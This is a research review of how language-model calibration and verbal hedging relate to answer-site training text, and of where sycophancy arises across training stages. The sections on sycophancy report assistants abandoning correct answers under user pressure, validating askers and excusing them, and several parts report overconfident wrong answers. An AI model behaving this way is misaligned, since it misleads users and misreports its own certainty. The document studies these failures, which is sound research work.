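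The original GPT-3 was less accurate after phrases of certainty (40%) than after phrases of doubt (47%). On one set of questions, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The gap between certainty and doubt was smaller in GPT-4, at about three points. However, adding a phrase of doubt did not usually raise accuracy above that of a plain question. On the same set, GPT-3 scored 63% with no phrase, and only "Online says it's" did better, at 66%.

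The team looked for a cause by counting phrases in the Stack Exchange part of The Pile. The last two rows below break down the count for certainty.

| Phrases | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five phrases of doubt, such as "I think" and "it could be" | 222 | 436 |
| Seven phrases of certainty, such as "I know" and "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
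| "I know" alone | 245 | 69 |
| The other six phrases of certainty | 34 | 35 |

On Stack Exchange, phrases of certainty were more than twice as common in questions as in answers, while phrases of doubt were about twice as common in answers. Zhou and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating this pattern. A person who sounds certain is often asking a question, so a correct answer is less likely to come next. This explanation is a conjecture, because the team did not train a model on text with different counts to see whether its behaviour changed.

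The breakdown by phrase weakens the conjecture, because "I know" accounts for the whole difference in certainty between questions and answers. The other six phrases are equally common in both. "I know" was not among the fifty phrases in the prompts (the closest was "We know it's"), so the counts don't explain why "I'm certain it's" did badly. The finding about doubt is stronger, because even without "I think", the remaining phrases of doubt appear 134 times per million words in answers and 60 times in questions.

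Odd phrasing could also explain part of the drop in accuracy. Phrases that take the truth of the answer for granted lowered accuracy the most. GPT-3 scored 14% on capital cities with "We realize it's", while many other phrases led to a perfect score. But hardly anyone answers a quiz question that way. The team found no link between accuracy and how predictable each phrase was to the model. That rules out a simple effect of rare wording, though a common phrase can still be strange after a question.

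People also use these phrases for purposes other than reporting how sure they are. In a sample the researchers read by hand, askers wrote "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or to fit in, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and answerers wrote "I think" 25 times to soften an instruction or a correction. Percentages were just as unreliable. Of 100 posts containing "100%", only three used it to mean complete certainty, while 44 used it with a negation, and half of those 44 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". When the prompt included "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 answered 57% of one set of questions correctly, and accuracy generally fell when the number rose from 90% to 100%.

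Testing the conjecture would require tracing a model's expressions of confidence back to its training text. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) describes a method for this. For each answer, it finds ten training examples that resemble the question and answer and ten that resemble only the expression of confidence. It then uses training gradients to estimate which group influenced the stated confidence more. If the second group usually has more influence, the model is copying a way of speaking rather than drawing on what it has read about the subject.

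Stack Exchange is also a poor stand-in for a homework site. Someone who describes two failed attempts, like the asker of the poker question, has many reasons to write "I know" that someone who pastes in an exercise lacks. On Stack Exchange itself, the listed phrases of doubt appear only about 64 times per thousand answers and the phrases of certainty about 15 times. The lists are short and miss many expressions, but a typical answer seems to just state what to do.

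### Hedging on other answer sites

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". Counts of hedges on other sites are rare, and they depend heavily on which words and phrases the researchers included. In *IMHO*, Mamani Sanchez and Vogel (2013) searched 172,253 posts on a software company's support forum for 185 words and phrases, and 107,134 of the posts (62%) contained at least one. Their list included words such as "sometimes" and "seem", so the forum's members weren't necessarily ten times as doubtful as people on Stack Exchange.

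Posts without hedges received the fewest "kudos", the forum's mark of approval, which is some evidence that communities don't always reward a confident tone. But longer posts are more likely to contain a hedge and have more room for useful advice, so length could explain part of the result. Members could give kudos for any reason, and nobody checked whether the posts were correct.

On Yahoo Answers, confident wording made little difference to which answer won. For *Incorporate Credibility into Context for the Best Social Media Answers* (2010), Su, Chen and Huang collected 10,000 questions and trained a program to tell best answers from the others, using roughly equal numbers of each. When the program used only words such as "definitely", "probably", "must" and "heard", it was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and slightly less than 53% when it used all the words in the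 answer. Accuracy reached about 60% only when the program also used pairs of neighbouring words and a measure of how relevant the answer was to the question.

Su and colleagues expected doubt to signal a poor answer. One of their examples came from someone who was "not sure" but had always heard that looking directly at the sun is bad for the eyes. That advice is correct, so the writer's doubt was a poor guide to its accuracy.

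These studies measured votes and kudos, so they don't show whether confident answers are more often right. No study of Brainly, Chegg or Quora seems to have measured this either. If hedging on these sites is only weakly related to accuracy, a model can reduce its loss by learning when people hedge, but that won't teach it to hedge when it is likely to be wrong. This is an inference, and the model could still learn to hedge better from careful writing elsewhere in the corpus.

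### How models word their answers

Current models usually state their mistakes without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

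Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Only 2.1% contained an emphatic word such as "definitely", and the rest were ordinary statements. The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a hedge was a useful warning when it appeared. If you picked one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong one would have the more doubtful wording about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

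The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though missing information should have made them more cautious. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged some hedging. The coding of hedges was also somewhat uncertain, since the two raters agreed only moderately at first and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

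Readers don't treat a plain statement as neutral. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident various sentences sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages for some of the published examples:

| Wording | Average rating |
|---|---|
| "I'm positive that…" | 90 |
| A plain statement | 78 |
| "The general consensus is that…" | 70 |
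| "If I recall correctly, it might have been…" | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm…" | 35 |

These numbers are rough because they come from only one sentence per wording. But they suggest that a plain "It travels 100 m" sounds about as confident as "I'm fairly sure", even if the model gave the answer a probability of 60%.

Asking a model for a percentage doesn't solve the problem. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), the original study of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, found that every model tested overstated its confidence. The chat format is part of the cause. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. They varied only whether the answer appeared as the model's own reply or as part of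 the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. Answer sites probably have little to do with this gap, since developers introduce the assistant's role mainly in post-training.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers can often read the probability of an answer directly from a model. They then test its calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, give the usual definition. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

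$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every $p$ from 0 to 1, where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer and $Y$ is the correct one. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, for example, 70% should be correct.

Real tests have a limited number of questions, so researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

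$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points | 0.0 |
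| 70% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 20 points | 10.0 |
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points | 1.5 |

The ECE is 0 + 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 percentage points, or 0.115. Most of it comes from the 100 answers in the middle row.

A model can have a low ECE without knowing much or giving useful confidence estimates. For example, a model that gives every answer a probability of 50% and gets half of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. ECE also counts underconfidence the same as overconfidence.

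### Why training matches the corpus

The middle row could come from a model that has learned its corpus perfectly. Imagine 100 homework questions, each with two competing answers. For every question, 70% of the pages give one answer and 30% give the other. If the model gives the majority answer a probability $p$, its average penalty is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, so the penalty is lowest at $p = 0.7$. With natural logarithms, this minimum penalty is about 0.61.

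Now suppose that only 50 of the 100 majority answers are true, and that nothing in the text shows which ones. The model gives these answers a probability of 70%, so it is 20 points overconfident. Lowering its probabilities to 50% would make it perfectly calibrated but raise the average penalty to 0.69, so training pushes it back to 70%. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people wrote each answer, and here people agree on the majority answers more often than those answers are true.

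Matching the corpus can also make a model underconfident. In the earlier example, four of the ten answers were correct and six were wrong. If the wrong answers all differ, a model that matches the corpus would always choose the correct answer to such questions but give it a probability of only 40%. Scattered mistakes on homework sites should therefore make a model underconfident, while shared misconceptions should make it overconfident. In Krestnikov's experiments, the correct answer got more than its share when errors were random, which suggests that real training somewhat reduces the underconfidence.

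In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain more generally why models become calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions, but only 60% of its answers match the text it is trained to predict. It could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence whenever it is 70% confident. The team prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds these easy improvements, provided the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

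This argument applies to questions that resemble the training text. A model calibrated in this way is calibrated to the answers that text would give, and to the truth only where the two agree. (Calibration doesn't rule out false answers, either. Krestnikov cites a proof that calibrated models must hallucinate at a rate set by the corpus.)

Some evidence suggests that popularity raises confidence in wrong answers. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models fail to recall a fact, they tend to name someone or something more popular than the right answer, or more often mentioned alongside the subject of the question. Models also gave higher probabilities to the more popular wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis, *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models were less likely to class a statement as false when the frequency elicited for it was higher. Both results are correlations,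 and a name's popularity is only a rough guide to how often people wrote the false answer itself.

### The calibration of base models

In an early test in 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave their answers were a poor guide to whether those answers were right. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of almost 100% and "photosynthesis" almost none. But the T5-based system they describe as especially badly calibrated had already been trained on question answering, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone does.

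Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues reported much better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with size. The format mattered a lot, because the models had to see all the options, each labelled with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

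Nakkiran and colleagues extended the tests to questions without multiple-choice options. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, using trivia, mathematics and questions chosen to be hard. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Less accurate models were no worse calibrated than more accurate ones.

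These results are fairly reassuring about answer sites. Base models train on the web, including its bad answers, and are still well calibrated on ordinary questions. A model can be well calibrated even if it gets many answers wrong, so a corpus full of mistakes could lower its accuracy without making it overconfident. But the tests don't isolate the effect of answer sites, and good average calibration on trivia questions could easily hide a group of misconceptions to which the model assigns high probability.

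Base models lost their calibration and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school-level problems, their wrong answers varied between attempts, so the most common answer was nearly always right even when it made up a modest share of the samples.

The evidence on calibration for popular misconceptions is mixed. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur had Google's Gemini 1.0 models answer questions and then estimate how likely their answers were to be true. The base models were well calibrated on trivia but not on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if they matched the corpus. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the models chose from lettered options. Seeing the true answer beside the myth may help a model recognise a trick question, but a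 student who asks a chatbot about a braking car doesn't give it a list of options.

### What post-training does to calibration

Much of this calibration disappears when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They measured calibration on all four options for each question.

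| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

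Every assistant was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. The average calibration error rose from about 6 points to 22. The training itself accounted for 13 of the additional 16 points, and the chat format for the rest. The pattern was similar, with larger errors, when the researchers asked the models to state their confidence. For confidence stated as a percentage, the average error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the assistants. Base models can thus have well-calibrated probabilities and still state their confidence inaccurately.

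The kind of post-training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral 7B model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were both better calibrated than a version that also went through preference training. Unlike preference training, fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so it still rewards probabilities that match the text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research in which the models that score replies during preference training favoured confident replies whether or not they were correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that this loss of calibration persists because developers optimise what they measure, and they seldom measure calibration.

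The loss of calibration can be severe in products people already use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' devices and found that its confidence was near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy.

Overconfidence in a finished chatbot is weak evidence about its pretraining data. A homework site may have taught the model a wrong answer, and preference training may then have raised that answer's probability from moderate to very high. Kadavath and colleagues found that they could correct much of this overconfidence in their own assistants by adjusting the temperature. For example, if a model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of about 2.6 changes them to 70% and 30%. This helps when training has made all the probabilities too extreme, but it can't target the questions on which people share a misconception, because the same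 adjustment applies to every question.

### Turning probabilities into words

Without training, a model with good probabilities doesn't reliably choose words that match them, though in principle it could. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compared the phrases models use to express uncertainty with the models' internal confidence. The models ranked the phrases in a somewhat consistent order across tasks, but they often used different phrases at similar levels of confidence. Larger models used each phrase more consistently, but the confidence levels behind different phrases were no better separated.

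Examples in the prompt help only a little in matching a model's wording to its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues showed GPT-3 about fifty answers, adding a phrase of doubt after those it had assigned a low probability. Of its new answers, 74% of the hedged ones were correct, compared with 83% of the unhedged ones. When the examples instead marked high-probability answers with a phrase of certainty, about 79% of the new answers were correct, with or without the phrase.

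Some systems' wording matches their accuracy better. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a question-answering system built on the open model Qwen was right 79.9% of the time when it worded its answer as confident or certain, 41.7% when likely, and 28.3% when unsure. A user could rely on that wording, but two-thirds of the answers had none of these phrases, and those were right 58.7% of the time.

Chaudhry and colleagues trained the Gemini models to hedge. They measured each model's confidence in its own answers, corrected it using questions with known answers, and translated it into phrases such as "highly unlikely", using a survey of how people interpret such phrases. They then fine-tuned the models on answers with these phrases attached, and the models' wording matched their accuracy well on new trivia questions. The method worked best when the phrase came after the answer. The team left TruthfulQA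 out of this training because the models' confidence on it was too inaccurate, even after correction. The method can teach a model to say it is unsure only where its probabilities already show some doubt, which they may not do for a widely shared homework mistake.

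## Why models agree with the asker

A chatbot that would otherwise answer 50 m to the car question may agree with a student who adds, "I got 100 m. Is that right?" Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.

On Yahoo Answers and Brainly, the asker picks the best answer, so members have a reason to write what the asker wants to hear. If they do, the pretraining data will contain many questions followed by agreeable replies, and a model trained on it may learn to agree with the asker too.

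Letting askers pick the best answer may not teach models to agree with them. A crawled page can include the answers the asker didn't choose, and the training loss gives them the same weight as the chosen one. The asker's choice therefore affects the model only if it changes what people post or which answers stay on the page. Many homework questions also contain no view to agree with, because the student has only copied out an exercise.

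### Two early results that disagree

Perez and colleagues (2022) tested whether models from the AI company Anthropic agree with the opinions of the person asking. In each prompt, a person gave a short biography and an opinion, then asked a related question with two possible answers. For example, a researcher who values work on interpreting "black box" models asked whether most of that work was on the wrong track. The large pretrained models strongly favoured the answer that matched the person's opinion, and preference training neither increased nor removed this tendency.

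Perez and colleagues suggested that models agree with the asker because pretraining text contains many conversations between people with similar views, such as those on Reddit. This differs from the idea that askers reward agreement, because people who share an opinion may gather in the same place without trying to please each other.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, ran one of the tests on OpenAI's models and got a very different result. The base model davinci agreed with the person 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Larger base models agreed no more often than smaller ones. In an earlier, rougher run, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had further training, agreed more than 90% of the time.

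The Anthropic result looked to nostalgebraist like a strange failure of calibration, because nothing in the prompt gave a base model reason to expect that the assistant would share the person's opinion. Perez asked whether the two teams had calculated agreement differently. They had, but using Anthropic's method barely changed the OpenAI results. Matching the wording of Anthropic's prompt more closely changed the agreement rate to 56.7% for davinci and 52.6% for davinci-002. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's "pretrained" models had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, but Perez had told nostalgebraist that they had not.

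The disagreement may therefore reflect a real difference between the companies' models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of test to three newer base models, which agreed with the person 71% to 72% of the time. On questions about language-processing research, the subject nostalgebraist had used, the models agreed 67% to 78% of the time. These scores aren't strictly comparable with nostalgebraist's, because Yang and colleagues had another model judge written replies and discarded unclear ones, whereas nostalgebraist read the probabilities directly. Even so, the OpenAI result doesn't hold for all base models.

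### A claim before the question

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested models on facts instead of opinions. They used 13 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from five groups of related models, each with a base model and at least one assistant trained from it. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how the answer probabilities changed.

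They separated the effect of the sentence from how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. If $a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ is the suggested one, the effect, which they call the push, is

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)},$$

where $p_0$ is a probability without the suggestion and $p_s$ is a probability with it. The first term is the lead of the model's own answer. The model switches to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as that lead.

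Suppose one model gives "50 m" a probability of 80% and "100 m" a probability of 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the correct answer. The student's suggestion of 100 m divides these odds by six, making them 2 to 3, and the model switches. Another model starts with 98% and 2%, or 49 to 1. The same suggestion lowers its odds to about 8 to 1, and it keeps the right answer. Counting only changed answers would make the second model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion divided both models' odds by six.

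Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer over the alternatives by between two and twenty, which is consistent with the damage post-training does to calibration. An assistant may therefore change its answer less often than its base model even if it gives the user's claim at least as much weight.

Every base model gave some weight to claims in the prompt, and the weight depended on the speaker. A professor's claim moved the probabilities more than one from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions in each group of models on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the suggestion that had more effect on the base model also had more effect on the finished assistant.

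The differences between speakers were modest in the base models. The unreliable stranger's claim had about as much effect as the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which only mentions B. A claim by a professor or the user shifted the odds by roughly another factor of 2.7. That factor was between about 7 and 55 in the finished versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed close to the base models' value in Llama 3.1.

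A model could learn this from almost any text. An answer stated in a document often appears again, and the rest of the document is more likely to accept an answer if it comes from a professor. The result fits the idea that models learn which sources to trust, and it doesn't require a corpus full of people trying to please each other. Merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so some of the apparent deference is just repetition.

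"I insist the answer is B" had more effect than the professor's statement, even though insisting made a professor or a stranger less persuasive. This better fits the idea that the model is pleasing the asker. The model may give special weight to the person it is answering, but the first-person wording could also have some other effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### An objection after the answer

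Yao and colleagues also let the models answer first and then had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply gave the model no new information and no alternative answer. They sorted the questions into five groups by how firmly each model held its correct answer. The three base models they could test gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group, and almost none in the firmest group. The finished assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

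Naming a wrong answer had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Mistral's base model kept the answers it was most confident in, while Llama 3.1's changed about half of its answers regardless of confidence.

Other researchers found much more yielding in base models, but their tests were different:

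| Study | Answer in dispute | What the user says | Result for base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | The model's own correct answer | "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." | 20% or less given up in nearly every group |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's own correct answer | A wrong answer, sometimes with invented evidence | 59% to 78% of attempts succeeded |
| Huang and Cai | A verdict written by the researchers | The opposite verdict | In OLMo 3 7B, 54 points more changes than after a neutral remark |

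Yang and colleagues used SycEval, a test with questions about school mathematics and medicine. After a model answered correctly, another model wrote arguments for a wrong answer. Every argument stated that wrong answer rather than only objecting to the correct one, and some added a claim of expertise, an explanation or a citation to an invented paper. Half of the arguments came in a fresh prompt, before the question, so the score combines the two situations that Yao and colleagues separated.

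The prompts may also have raised the base models' scores. When an argument followed the first answer, the base models had to continue a text that ended with "Revised Answer:". Those words imply that the answer changed, so a model that predicts text would probably give a different one. The assistants received the argument as an ordinary chat message.

Post-training lowered the overall SycEval scores, but mainly in mathematics, where the sycophancy rate fell from 55–77% in the base models to 25–61% in the final ones. On medical questions the rate rose in two of the three model families, and the final rates were 72–82%. A model that gets better at school mathematics may become harder to argue out of a correct answer without becoming less sycophantic in general.

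In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) used short moral stories to test whether a model changes its verdict when the user objects. In one, the narrator puts peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, for example that this was wrong. The user then said it was acceptable, objected without giving a verdict, or made a neutral remark about looking at the question again. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after either objection than after the neutral remark.

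They tested each story with both verdicts as the starting point, so the model often had to defend one it would not have chosen. Giving up such a verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Only two verdicts were possible, so even a bare objection implied the other one. Yao and colleagues found that their base models changed their answers more often after bare objections on a set of two-option questions, probably for the same reason.

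Base models may tend to follow an answer that somebody supplies but mostly ignore someone who only expresses displeasure when they have chosen their own answer from several options. That would fit most of the results, but Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and others (2026) in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time after a simple challenge.

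### When yielding appears in training

Yang and colleagues tested three model families for sycophancy, from the base model to the finished assistant. They used SycEval, the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, and ELEPHANT, which measures how models treat people who ask for personal advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
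|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
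| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

On ELEPHANT, the average score rose from 47% in the base models to 78% after fine-tuning on example replies, then hardly changed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. These results suggest that fine-tuning on example replies contributes more to sycophancy than preference training does, at least in small open models. Many researchers had blamed preference training because the people who compare replies often like agreeable ones.

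Human preferences may still be responsible indirectly. Stronger models wrote many of the example replies, and those models had already been through preference training. Fine-tuning on their replies could teach another model to agree with the asker, even if its developer never collected any preferences.

The tests also measure more than one trait. A mid-training stage on reasoning data lowered SmolLM3's SycEval score from 65.9% to 24.5% but raised its agreement with opinions from 71.4% to 96.1%.

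Huang and Cai studied the period before post-training much more closely, testing 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, 504 of them from pretraining. In most lines, the models already yielded to users before post-training, and post-training could make them yield more or less. The typical change from base to final model was 11 percentage points on their scale.

In OLMo 3 7B, yielding to an opposing opinion jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. The jump came at the start of mid-training, when the developers first introduced instruction data, meaning requests paired with suitable replies. The published figures let us work out what changed:

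| | Changes after an opposing opinion | Changes after a neutral remark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first pretraining stage | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| 2,000 steps into mid-training | 91% | 32% | 59 points |

Of the 35-point increase, 21 points came from the model yielding to the user more often, and 14 from it changing its verdict less often when the user applied no pressure. Before mid-training, the model seems to have been bad at keeping track of the conversation. Instruction data may have taught it to treat disagreement, but not a neutral remark, as a reason to change its answer.

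The model's yielding to bare objections rose later, from about zero to 0.17 over the next 2,000 steps. Its agreement with an opinion in a single prompt stayed at about 0.33 throughout. This supports Yao and colleagues' distinction, because the new data changed how the model behaved in a conversation but not how it treated a claim before a question. It also helps explain why base models differ, because some, like OLMo 3's, have already seen instruction data.

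Instruction data doesn't explain every case. Apertus, an open model whose pretraining text included instruction-style sources, had a low score until fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint and showed no trend over 53 checkpoints. Huang and Cai say they can't isolate a cause, because the data, training method and length of training all changed together. The OLMo jump appeared only when they used plain speaker labels, because early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the chat format.

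The OLMo result is evidence against answer sites having a large effect, but they could still have a small one. After a whole stage of pretraining that included web text, the model's score was above zero, and forum text could have contributed to that. The score more than doubled soon after instruction data was added to training.

The base model's behaviour also predicted very little about which questions would make the finished assistant yield to an opposing opinion. Huang and Cai first accounted for questions on which the model changed its verdict even without pressure. In six final models, using the base model's behaviour then reduced the remaining prediction error by at most 15%, while using the checkpoint after preference training reduced it by between 85% and 98%.

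Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both started from Llama 3.1 8B, so they had identical pretraining, but an opposing opinion affected them very differently in the peanut story. It raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

### How people answer requests for advice

If models learned to please from people's replies, those replies should be fairly pleasing themselves. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this in *Social Sycophancy*, the paper that introduced ELEPHANT. They collected 3,027 questions about personal matters such as relationships and loneliness, along with human replies, from earlier studies of advice. They then had eight assistants answer the same questions. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators more than 83% of the time.

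The assistants offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies, compared with 22% for people. They used indirect language, such as hedged suggestions, in 87% of replies, compared with 20% for people, and accepted the assumptions behind the question in 90%, compared with 60%. For example, when someone who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless, GPT-4o gave tips, while a person replied that fear was a good ally.

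Yang and colleagues scored the human replies again, together with their own base and fine-tuned models:

| Who wrote the replies | Emotional validation | Indirect language | Accepts the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 19% | 63% |
| Base models, all replies | 22–30% | 20–35% | 80–86% |
| Base models, usable replies only | 37–47% | 37–59% | 91–94% |
| Fine-tuned models | 65–84% | 87–90% | 90–96% |

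A model that imitated these people would be much blunter than a typical assistant, which is evidence against the hypothesis as an explanation for comforting and indirect replies. The base models were closer to people, but how close depends on which replies we count, because only about a third to a half were coherent and relevant, and those were more validating than the rest.

The last column shows that people accepted the asker's assumptions most of the time, so a model could learn to do the same by imitating them. But the base models did it even more often, so imitation of replies like these doesn't fully explain the models' behavior.

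The human replies are also an imperfect stand-in for answer sites, because the dataset wasn't a sample of Yahoo Answers or Brainly and the askers didn't choose these replies as best answers. Askers on Yahoo Answers often said they chose a best answer because it offered emotional support, so the best answers there may be warmer than the replies in this dataset.

ELEPHANT's second source of human replies, r/AmITheAsshole, has the opposite problem. People on this Reddit forum describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Yang and colleagues found emotional validation in only 6.7% of the human replies to 2,000 of these posts. But Cheng and colleagues had chosen the posts because the top comment blamed the poster, so a low figure is to be expected.

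Cheng and colleagues found that assistants excused the poster in 42% of such cases on average. We can learn almost nothing about base models from the same test. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict, SmolLM3's base model excused 0.2% of the posters and OLMo 3's excused 99.7%, because each gave nearly the same verdict whatever the post said.

### Forum text on a sycophancy scale

Yang and colleagues also tried to measure the training text directly. They showed each final model 450 opinion questions, once followed by the answer that agreed with the person and once by the other answer. The average difference in the model's internal activity gave them a "sycophancy direction". They then passed samples of training text through the model and calculated

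$$s(x) = (\bar{a}(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat{v},$$

where $\bar{a}(x)$ is the model's average activity on text $x$, $\mu$ is the average over all the sampled training data, and $\hat{v}$ is the sycophancy direction. A positive score means that the text activates this direction more than the average training text does.

They also scored pairs of replies to Reddit posts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In each pair, one reply had at least twice the other's score from Reddit users.

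| Text | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| Fine-tuning replies | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preference-training replies | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Reddit replies, preferred | −0.114 | −0.155 | −0.142 |
| Reddit replies, less preferred | −0.120 | −0.165 | −0.149 |

At face value, this is evidence against the hypothesis. Pretraining text scores below average in all three families, and Reddit replies score even lower. The lowest of the 54 datasets scored for OLMo 3, at −0.104, was also based on Reddit, although its name suggests that it contains flashcards made from the posts.

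However, the comparison between stages is weak. The pretraining samples came from filtered web pages, mathematics pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia, and no answer site was scored separately. Meta has not published the pretraining corpus for Tülu 3's base model, so the samples for Tülu 3 came from substitute data.

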